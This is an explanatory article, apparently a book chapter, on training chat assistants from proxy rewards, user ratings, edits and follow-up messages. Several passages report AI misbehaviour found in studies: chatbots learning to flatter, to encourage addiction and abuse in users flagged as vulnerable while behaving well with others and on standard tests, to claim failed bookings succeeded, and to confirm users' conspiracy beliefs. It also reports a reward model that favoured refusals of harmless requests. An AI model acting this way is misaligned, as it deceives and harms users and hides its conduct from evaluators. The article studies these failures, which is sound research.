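At first, training mostly replaces useless replies with useful ones, and both averages rise. Once few useless replies remain, training can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing useful replies with flattery. The company sees only the proxy reward, which rises from each row of the table to the next, so it can't tell from its log that β = 0.5 is the best of these settings.

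*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Leo Gao and others (2023) in which language models' true performance began to fall when their KL divergence from the starting model grew too large. A moderate KL penalty can therefore be useful, but Kwa and colleagues also proved that in some circumstances it offers no protection.

### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

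The proof concerns heavy-tailed rewards, in which extreme values are much more common than in, for example, a normal distribution. Suppose training raises the share of outputs with a reward above t to 1/t. This adds about 1 or more to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence required depends on how rare those outputs were originally. The table compares a light-tailed case, in which their original probability is e⁻ᵗ, with a heavy-tailed one, in which it is 1/t².

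| Threshold t | New share of outputs above it | KL, light-tailed | KL, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.006 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can reach any average reward with a KL divergence from the prior policy arbitrarily close to zero, by going further into the tail. But if the extreme rewards come from errors in the proxy rather than exceptionally good outputs, a policy that hardly differs from the prior policy will hardly serve users any better.

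Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that the reward grows without limit while the result is no better than before training. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not find them.

Another theorem shows that lowering β raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. The flattery example doesn't meet the independence condition, because the replies with the largest errors are also the worst ones. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent either. Light tails therefore rule out the extreme failure but not ordinary over-optimisation.

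To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but one test on random text was ambiguous. They also ran a search algorithm to find text with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search may have missed better examples, but it found nothing close to the extreme rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

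A reward of 0 or 1 for a backspace or a click can't be heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum. Minutes watched, messages sent and money spent have no natural maximum. A click reward divided by a very small probability of attention also has none, unless engineers cap the weights. A cap prevents the extreme failure, but the assistant in the flattery example still ended up flattering people most of the time, even though no reward was above 1.5.

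### Reward models with inherited values

The KL penalty acts on the policy, but an existing model usually influences the reward too. Engineers commonly build a reward model from a language model that can already chat, replacing the part that outputs words with one that outputs a score. Some companies have used Llama, Meta's family of open models, in this way to predict heart reactions or whether a user will continue a conversation. The reward model keeps much of what the language model learned, including some of its preferences.

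In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, Google's family of open models. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary. They then compared the scores for words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", with those for words associated with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

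Compared with Gemma-based models, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, as one would expect from a difference in values. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

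The researchers traced the difference to the underlying language models with the help of the KL formula. Rearranged, the formula shows that any two models π₁ and π₂ define a reward,

R(a) = β · log(π₂(a)/π₁(a)) + constant,

for which π₂ is the best policy if training starts from π₁. To stop very improbable tokens from dominating, the researchers weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. Taking a small Gemma model as the start and a small Llama model as the result, they found that "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 tokens. "Love" came second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried.

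To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on the same human comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank early in training, leveled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In other runs, removing most of the gap took 100,000 or more comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen, another family of open models, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also showed a large gap, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write.

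In X2T's handwriting study, by contrast, the classifier's starting weights soon stopped mattering. That classifier had only 27 possible outputs and received feedback on all of them. Comparisons between chat replies cover a tiny part of what a language model can write, so a preference for "freedom" may survive because few of the comparisons are relevant to it. Product logs can contain many more examples than the researchers used, but training on them will correct only the values that affect what users click on or react to.

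The starting model therefore influences the final assistant through both factors of the formula π₀ · exp(R/β). Lowering β weakens the influence of π₀ but strengthens the influence of R, including whatever R inherited from the starting model. If that inheritance alone makes the reward model score one kind of reply 0.1 higher, the odds of that reply rise by 11% with β = 1 and by 172% with β = 0.1.

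The study mostly examined one-word answers, and its own training runs used models with two or three billion parameters. Those runs used explicit comparisons rather than clicks or copies. The study shows that the values persist in the scores, but it didn't train assistants on those scores to measure how much the difference would affect longer conversations.

### Predicting clicks before anyone has clicked

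A language model can also supply the prior for a simpler learner that chooses from a fixed list, such as possible headlines for an article. Here the prior is an initial guess about how often people will click on each option. Researchers measure the benefit as a reduction in regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) used records of 17,681 headline tests that the publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They trained a Llama model to predict click rates. The model picked the most-clicked headline in 47% of new tests, which had about four headlines on average. This is better than guessing but not good enough to replace experiments.

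LOLA therefore treats each prediction as if it came from n₀ earlier displays of the headline. After n real displays and c clicks, the estimated click rate is

(c + m · n₀)/(n + n₀),

where m is the predicted rate. The researchers set n₀ to 1,000. If the model predicts 2% and the first 1,000 real displays produce 10 clicks, the estimate is (10 + 20)/2,000, or 1.5%. After 9,000 displays and 90 clicks it is 1.1%, close to the observed rate of 1%.

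LOLA adds a bonus to each estimate, which is larger for headlines with few displays so that it doesn't stop showing them too early. It also calculates this total without the model's prediction and uses the smaller of the two totals. This limits the effect of the model overrating a poor headline, because data from real displays soon lowers the total that excludes the prediction.

In simulations based on the recorded click rates, LOLA's advantage over an ordinary learner was largest when traffic was low, and its advantage over using the predictions alone was largest when traffic was high.

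| Displays per headline | Extra clicks compared with learning without predictions | Extra clicks compared with predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 0.1% (not significant) |
| 200 | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The second total was a kind of insurance. It reduced clicks by 0.74% at 50 displays per headline and increased them by 0.47% at 1,000. But Ye and colleagues measured success only in clicks, so a prior that favoured misleading headlines would have counted as good.

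### A live test on a comics platform

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a live A/B test of the same idea at Naver Webtoon, a Korean platform for online comics. The platform shows readers' comments to attract people to new titles. It chooses them with Thompson sampling. For each comment, the learner draws a random click rate from the range consistent with the evidence, then shows the ten comments with the highest draws. Comments with little evidence have wide ranges, so they sometimes draw high rates and are shown.

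Three groups of about 595,000 users each were compared over four weeks. One group's learner started with no information about the comments. The other two started with scores from GPT-4.1, one adjusted for how the comment might appeal to men or women and the other for how well it conveyed what was distinctive about the title. Those two learners treated each score as if it came from 40 displays. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

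| Starting estimates | Clicks per display | Clicks followed by reading | Readings per 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.819% | 41.1% | 7.5 |
| Adjusted for gender | 1.846% | 41.6% | 7.7 |
| Adjusted for content | 1.716% | 41.7% | 7.1 |

With the content scores, clicks fell by 5.68% relative to the first group, the only statistically significant difference. Lee and colleagues interpret the result as a trade of immediate clicks for more committed readers. But readings per click rose too little to make up for the lost clicks, so readings per display fell by about 4%.

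The language model's scores were more useful for comments with little feedback. When a comment had been displayed 10 to 49 times, the gender scores raised the click rate by 9.5% and the content scores raised it by 7.8%. Beyond 200 displays, the gender scores still raised the click rate by 3.1%, but the content scores lowered it by 4.2%. The gains from the gender scores came mostly from male users, with no significant change in clicks among women.

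The loss may have occurred because the scores were much too high as estimates of click rates. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to score typical comments between 0.10 and 0.30, while the actual click rate was below 2%. A comment with a score of 0.2 starts with an estimate of about 21%, and after 40 real displays and one click the estimate is still 12%. Overestimating every comment by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking, but the content adjustment could add up to 1 to a comment's score.

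Unlike in LOLA, the influence of the prior also did not fade. The learner counted only the last seven days of feedback, in which the median comment had 12 displays. For such a comment, the prior's 40 imaginary displays kept more than three-quarters of the weight indefinitely. Both versions with language-model scores showed fewer different comments than the version without. A strong prior can therefore make a feed more repetitive, and comments that the language model underrates are shown less often, which leaves less feedback to correct the mistake.

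### When the starting estimates are wrong

Before the Webtoon test, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, used a language model to simulate many people choosing between options. They trained a learner on those choices before it received real ones, which cut early regret by 14–17% in a simulated charity campaign and by 19–20% on data from a survey experiment.

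Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested the limits of this method on three American surveys, in which people chose between vaccines, immigrants to admit or places to visit. They reversed some of GPT-4o's synthetic choices before training. The table shows the change in regret on the vaccine survey, compared with a learner that started with no information.

| Choices reversed | 1,000 synthetic choices | 10,000 synthetic choices |
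|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
| 50% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

More synthetic data improved a good start but made a bad one much worse. At 50% the choices are no better than random, but the learner still treats them as evidence and becomes confident too early.

Bayley and colleagues also replaced some of the choices with random ones and concluded that this is much less harmful than reversing them, because it never left the learner worse off than starting with no information. But the comparison is uneven. With two options, a random replacement matches the original choice half the time, so their highest setting, 70% random, is equivalent to reversing only 35% of the choices. The table shows that reversing 35% wouldn't be expected to do harm either.

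The models' own errors are more worrying than errors the researchers added. On the travel survey, 3,000 unaltered choices from Qwen 3 increased regret by 2.4%, whereas the same number from GPT-4o reduced it by 1.7%. Results also varied between versions of the same model. An older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave larger gains on all three surveys than the version used for the main results.

The paper's theory relates these outcomes to the distance between the learner's starting preferences and people's real ones, giving more weight to differences that the synthetic data covers heavily. Within each survey, the models with the smallest distance helped the most. But calculating the distance required the real survey answers, which a company launching a new product doesn't have. The distances also weren't comparable between surveys, so no single threshold separated helpful starts from harmful ones.

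Even a small error in the starting data can matter if it changes which option looks best. The 2019 paper *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* gives an example with two options. The first always has a loss of 0.5. The second has a slightly higher loss in the starting data but a slightly lower one in reality. A learner that trusts the starting data keeps choosing the first option and so gets little evidence about the second. The paper proves that this learner can do worse than one that ignores the starting data.

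Another way to limit the damage is to let the language model's influence depend on its past performance. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) has the language model predict after each round what the options that were not chosen would have earned. The learner then weights these predictions by how well calibrated the model is. The paper finds that the predictions help when the model has relevant background knowledge and hurt when the options are described by features it can't interpret.

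## Conversation logs as a source of reward

Once a product has users, its developers can learn from recorded conversations instead of guessing what people will like. Amazon was doing this with its voice assistant Alexa by 2019. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that replaced requests Alexa had misheard or couldn't interpret with ones it could handle. If Alexa heard "play maj and dragons", the system changed this to "play imagine dragons" without asking the user.

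The Alexa system learned replacement wordings for requests from three months of logs. The engineers divided the logs into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session counted as a failure if it ended with the user interrupting ("stop") or with Alexa unable to carry out the request. Any other ending counted as a success, including when the user said nothing more. A rephrased request suggested both that the first wording had failed and what the user had meant.

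Suppose 100 people say "play maj and dragons". Seventy give up after an error message, and 30 try "play imagine dragons", which works for 27 of them. The system scores the second wording 0.27 and the first 0, so it replaces the first with the second. If the 70 who gave up wanted the same band, this should raise successes from 27 to 90. For longer sequences of attempts, the system adds up the probabilities with a Markov chain, a model in which the next request depends only on the current one.

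People sometimes rephrase a request because they have settled for something else. The system learned to replace a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter five" with "Carter four", perhaps because requests for "Carter five" often failed for a while. But when annotators examined 5,679 replacements, they found 12 that helped for every one that did harm. In an A/B test, the replacements reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%.

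The replacements then changed the logs the system was learning from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. Once Alexa corrects "play theme" to "play team by Lorde", people stop rephrasing it, and "play theme" looks like a successful request. The system therefore drops the correction, the failures return, and it has to learn the correction again. Treating every replacement as the user's own words causes the opposite error, because a bad replacement makes a good request look faulty. The paper weights each replacement according to how well the request has done with and without it.

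### Conversations without a right answer

A request for a song usually has a right answer, and many people make the same request. Casual conversation has neither advantage, so researchers have looked for more general signs of success, such as the length of the conversation. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) examined conversations from Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for social chatbots. Users' ratings did not correlate with the approving or critical remarks they made while chatting, but longer conversations contained more approving remarks. This is weak evidence that length measures satisfaction, because users have more chances to make approving remarks in a longer conversation.

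In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested how a chatbot behaves when optimised for signals of this kind. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, and the messages users sent back. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each test conversation, and the classifier picked one.

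Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked for unwanted traits. The table's second column is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Signal the classifier predicts | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
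| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User replies in 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Only two differences in the second column, +12.0 and +9.5, are statistically significant. Rewarding the chatbot for getting any reply from the user made it more controversial but no better, possibly because provocative messages tend to get answers. Rewarding joy improved the chatbot's replies and halved the share that were controversial.

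The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per row. With that many replies, chance is unlikely to explain the halving, but it could easily explain the rise in unfriendly replies from 18 to 25. The chatbot also asked more questions under every signal. Some of that increase comes from the selection procedure, because choosing the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability raised the share of questions to 43%. Since the crowdworkers judged single replies, the experiment can't show whether people would tire of a chatbot that kept asking questions.

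### How much feedback chat logs contain

People who use a chatbot for work or study often respond to an answer in words, and a language model can sort those responses by type. How much feedback it finds depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Three teams have classified messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, counted only clear criticism or praise. Jin and colleagues also counted refinements of the request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, counted rephrasing and requests for clarification as negative feedback.

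| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Negative feedback | 17% |
| | Positive feedback | 1% |
| | Neutral | 82% |
| Jin and colleagues | Refined request or comment on the answer | 36% |
| | Same request repeated | 7% |
| | Praise | 2% |
| | New request | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues | Any feedback, in the user's second message | 88% (30 of 34) |

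The figures for Jin and colleagues are higher than the ones given earlier because they exclude the first message of each conversation, which can't contain feedback. The figure for Liu and colleagues comes from only 34 unusually long conversations, with about six follow-up messages each, whereas the average WildChat conversation has 2.54 turns. People who get what they want may leave, so long conversations probably contain more complaints than short ones.

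Automatic labelling adds errors of its own. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages they had marked by hand, and 61% of its flags were correct. The researchers agreed well but not perfectly with one another about which messages counted as feedback.

Even a correctly labelled message can be a poor guide to quality. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request and praise it when it complies. Liu and colleagues studied LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, and found that many of the requests followed by praise were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. The users were praising the model to encourage it to go further.

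### From follow-up messages to a reward model

Peng and colleagues built a reward model, WildReward, from these messages. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the users' reactions into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they were close in time and topic to one that showed approval, which added about 12,000 examples. They also had the language model look for complaints about justified refusals and corrected about 572 labels. They discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples with a level y from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

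For each conversation and reply, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training treats each as a separate yes/no question. If a user corrected an error (y = 2), the right answers are yes, no and no. The reward is then

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3),

which is the expected level. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. This formula makes every step between levels worth the same. A reply that is equally likely to bring rejection or positive engagement therefore scores 2, the same as one that is certain to need correcting, although users might much prefer one to the other.

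The researchers compared WildReward with eight reward models trained mostly on ordinary preference data. Each test measures how often a model picks the better reply.

| Test | What it covers | WildReward (8 billion parameters) | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A broad mix of tasks | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard | Correct replies against more attractively styled ones | 69.7% | 62.8% |
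| PPE Correctness | Factual and logical correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| PPE Human | Human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| JudgeBench | Difficult reasoning, maths and coding | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward did best where an answer's style could mislead a reward model. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. But WildReward was also built on Qwen3, a newer language model than the other reward models used, which may explain some of its ability to spot errors.

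Some of the labels may not reflect users' opinions. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to choose a level based on its own assessment of the assistant's answer. Where it did so, WildReward learned from that model's judgement instead of the user's. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The 572 corrected refusal labels make up only 0.3% of the data, but they made the smaller version of WildReward favor refusals much more often. On dangerous requests, it ranked a refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But it also did worse on harmless requests, where it ranked the helpful answer higher 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% without the corrections.

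To see whether the reward improves an assistant, the researchers trained a small Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses the fact, explained earlier, that a policy π defines a reward β · log(π/π₀). For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β · log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))),

which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, starting from the prior policy. During training, the Llama model wrote eight replies to each request, and WildReward's highest and lowest scores determined the pair. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for training with an ordinary reward model. When the Llama model's replies all came from before training, the average reached only 58.6, which is further evidence for the value of fresh outputs. However, a language model judged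 the two benchmarks with the largest gains, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would have complained less.

### Using what the user asked for

Users who complain often explain what was wrong with an answer, and a reward of 1 or 2 discards that information. Liu and colleagues tested whether the information helps. For conversations in which users had reacted negatively to an answer, they had GPT-4o-mini write a better one, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. Then they trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answer to the original request. The table shows how the models trained on WildChat data scored on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench.

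| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled good or bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

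Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint gave the best results on the short MT-Bench questions but lowered scores on the longer WildBench questions, where Vicuna scored worse than before training. With LMSYS data, showing the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, but on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral.

One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that the complaint contains wishes missing from the original request. Suppose a user asks for a summary and then says it should have been in French. A model that learns to answer the first message with a French summary learns to add things the user hasn't requested. This could help with a vague question but hurt when the instructions are already detailed. A separate comparison on LMSYS supports this. A reward model given only the original request preferred the answer written using the complaint 19% of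 the time. When given the complaint too, it preferred that answer 48% of the time, so even then the extra information brought no advantage.

Jin and colleagues had more success using DPO to train a model to prefer the answer rewritten after a user's complaint over the original, rather than to imitate the rewrite. They also gave the model a summary of the user's earlier preferences and discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. The resulting model outperformed strong alternatives at following instructions and adapting to individual users. They found that filtering was essential and that learning from preferences worked better than imitation, which may partly explain why their results differed from those of Liu and colleagues.

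To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had a small Llama model write new replies. They then used the users' complaints about ChatGPT's answers to correct Llama's. But if a user had asked ChatGPT for more statistics, for example, Llama's answer might already have included them.

The second method doesn't require users to complain. It generates 64 replies to a request, scores them with a reward model that also takes the summary of the user's preferences as input, and trains on the best and worst. The summary matters because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000, half preferred detailed answers and 36% preferred concise ones. The model trained this way won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark that corrects for length, and beat a version trained on the same requests without the summaries.

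The researchers also tested learning from complaints in mathematics, where average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Here they simulated the users, who made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Human annotators had already located the errors, so these complaints were much more reliable than those in a typical log.

### Edits to drafts

People who use an assistant to write emails or reports often correct its drafts. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat each edit as a comparison in which the edited text beats the draft. The edited text doesn't have to be ideal. If R* is the user's own reward, y the draft, ȳ the edited text and y* the best possible text, they assume that

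R*(ȳ) − R*(y) ≥ α · (R*(y*) − R*(y)) − ξ.

Here α is the share of the possible improvement that a typical edit achieves, and ξ allows for edits that fall short of this. If a draft is worth 4, the best text is worth 10, and α is 0.25, then an edit with no shortfall produces a text worth at least 5.5.

The researchers prove that over T drafts, the average gap between the assistant's text and the best text is at most

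(L + Σξ)/(αT),

where L is the learner's total loss in ranking drafts against edited texts. If edits achieve half as much improvement, the limit doubles, but the assistant can still approach the best text as long as L and Σξ grow more slowly than T. The theory also gives edits an advantage over asking people to choose between two drafts. Both of those drafts come from the assistant, whereas an edit can introduce wording that the assistant would rarely have tried.

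In the experiments, a language model trained as an expert stood in for the user. The assistant improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of each summary, and even when more than a third of the revisions were worse than the draft. GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for an assistant trained on choices between two drafts. But for the 67% result, the expert wrote a whole new summary slightly better than the draft, which is much more than most people do when they edit.

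Real edits also contain information that the assistant couldn't have known. If a user adds the date of a meeting to an email, the email is better, but a model that learns from comparing the draft with the edited version may start inventing dates. A user who sends a draft unchanged provides no such comparison, whether the draft was excellent or she was in a hurry.

### Approval of disempowering conversations

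Follow-up messages and edits can reveal faults that users notice. *Who's in Charge?* looked at conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users might not notice the faults. It calls a conversation potentially disempowering if it could distort the user's picture of reality, or if the user leaves moral judgements or personal decisions and actions to Claude. In one example, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the victims of a conspiracy. In another, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users when to send them.

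In 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency depended on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Among over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds and across subject areas. A reward based on these ratings could therefore encourage such interactions.

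When the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually occurred, approval was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that didn't fit their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude had drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings are unsurprising because expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers looked for. But users who regret a message a week later may never return to change their rating, and those who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to.

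The researchers also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which companies can use instead of training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times and used the preference model to select among the answers. Selecting from more answers hardly changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model neither encouraged them, as raw approval might, nor reliably prevented them.

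### What another answer would have done

The higher approval in the Claude ratings does not prove that users preferred the disempowering replies, because the log doesn't show how they would have rated different ones. To see how approval could mislead, suppose that 100 of 1,000 users want Claude to confirm a belief, and that these users rate generously. Claude confirms it for half of them and questions it for the rest.

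| Users | Reply | Number | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking confirmation | Confirms the belief | 50 | 80% |
| Seeking confirmation | Questions the belief | 50 | 90% |
| Everyone else | Ordinary reply | 900 | 60% |

The confirming replies have an approval rate of 80%, well above the 62.5% average, but the same kind of user liked the questioning replies even more. A reward model that didn't account for who was asking could learn to confirm beliefs because generous raters happened to receive confirming replies.

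Comparing users who made the same request would help if the answer each one received was chosen nearly at random. Alexa's engineers could compare results for a request with and without its replacement because many people had used the same words, and they removed replacements that performed significantly worse. Long chat messages and their replies rarely repeat. When a user regenerates an answer, the same request gets two replies, but most users who do this were unhappy with the first.

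WildReward and the methods of Jin and colleagues use a model to score answers that no user has seen. If the feedback it learned from reflects users' generosity rather than the quality of the answers, its predicted scores will too. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery avoided this problem through randomisation, but they tested replies about who was right in a dispute. They don't settle whether people who ask Claude to write their messages would be less satisfied if it first asked what they wanted to say.

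## Training on simulated users

A simulated user can react to any number of replies, including ones too dangerous to try on people, while a log contains each user's reaction to just one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to find out what a chatbot learns when approval is its only reward.

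The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated sixteenth. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs of replies. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

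Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 different openings for the conversations, which covered four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by drink, drugs, theft or violence | Support for giving in | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Any reply that didn't mention the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
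| Advice on a risky act | The user is unsure whether to start smoking, say, or skip medication | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To play down the danger, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved properly, except that it gave some bad advice about risky acts and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, they eventually made up 100% of replies to users who rewarded them. The researchers measured the version with the highest ratings because a company would release that one.

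### Finding the vulnerable users

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is reasonable in the booking setting, where users cannot see the hidden error, but many people seeking help with an addiction would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged it. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, which they called "gameable", and an independent group that did not reward encouragement of the addiction. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, like those a memory feature might keep. The notes might describe a vulnerable user as believing that the chatbot is infallible and an independent one as willing to examine his own behaviour.

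Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. In one test, it was given two almost identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, one independent and one vulnerable. The chatbot praised the independent owner for facing up to the harm he was causing, but told the vulnerable one that his staff were incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive.

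If encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by as much as it lowers an independent user's, it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds that a given user is vulnerable start at 1 to 49, so encouragement raises the expected rating only after a clue that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among independent users. The notes in the experiment mattered because they were easily clear enough to meet this threshold.

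In further tests, half of the users were vulnerable and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, the chatbot could tell them apart only by their next message. Even so, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, and also in 20% of those with independent users.

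In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers report that the chatbot was about as harmful to vulnerable users when they were rare as when they were common. They suggest that the number of such users in the data matters more than their share. If so, a product with millions of users would be at risk even if only a small share of them were vulnerable.

Selecting extreme ratings may also have contributed. If the researchers pooled all conversations and took the top 6.25%, the vulnerable 2% could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. Thumbs ratings in a real product may also give small groups outsized influence, because they come mostly from delighted and annoyed users. A reward that counted every click would not have this particular effect.

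### Why standard tests missed it

In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) give the trained chatbots' scores on three public tests, where higher scores are worse. The first measures whether answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether comments on a poem or an argument become kinder when the user claims to like it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence with toxic text.

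| Chatbot | Flattery in answers | Flattery in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on a risky act | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

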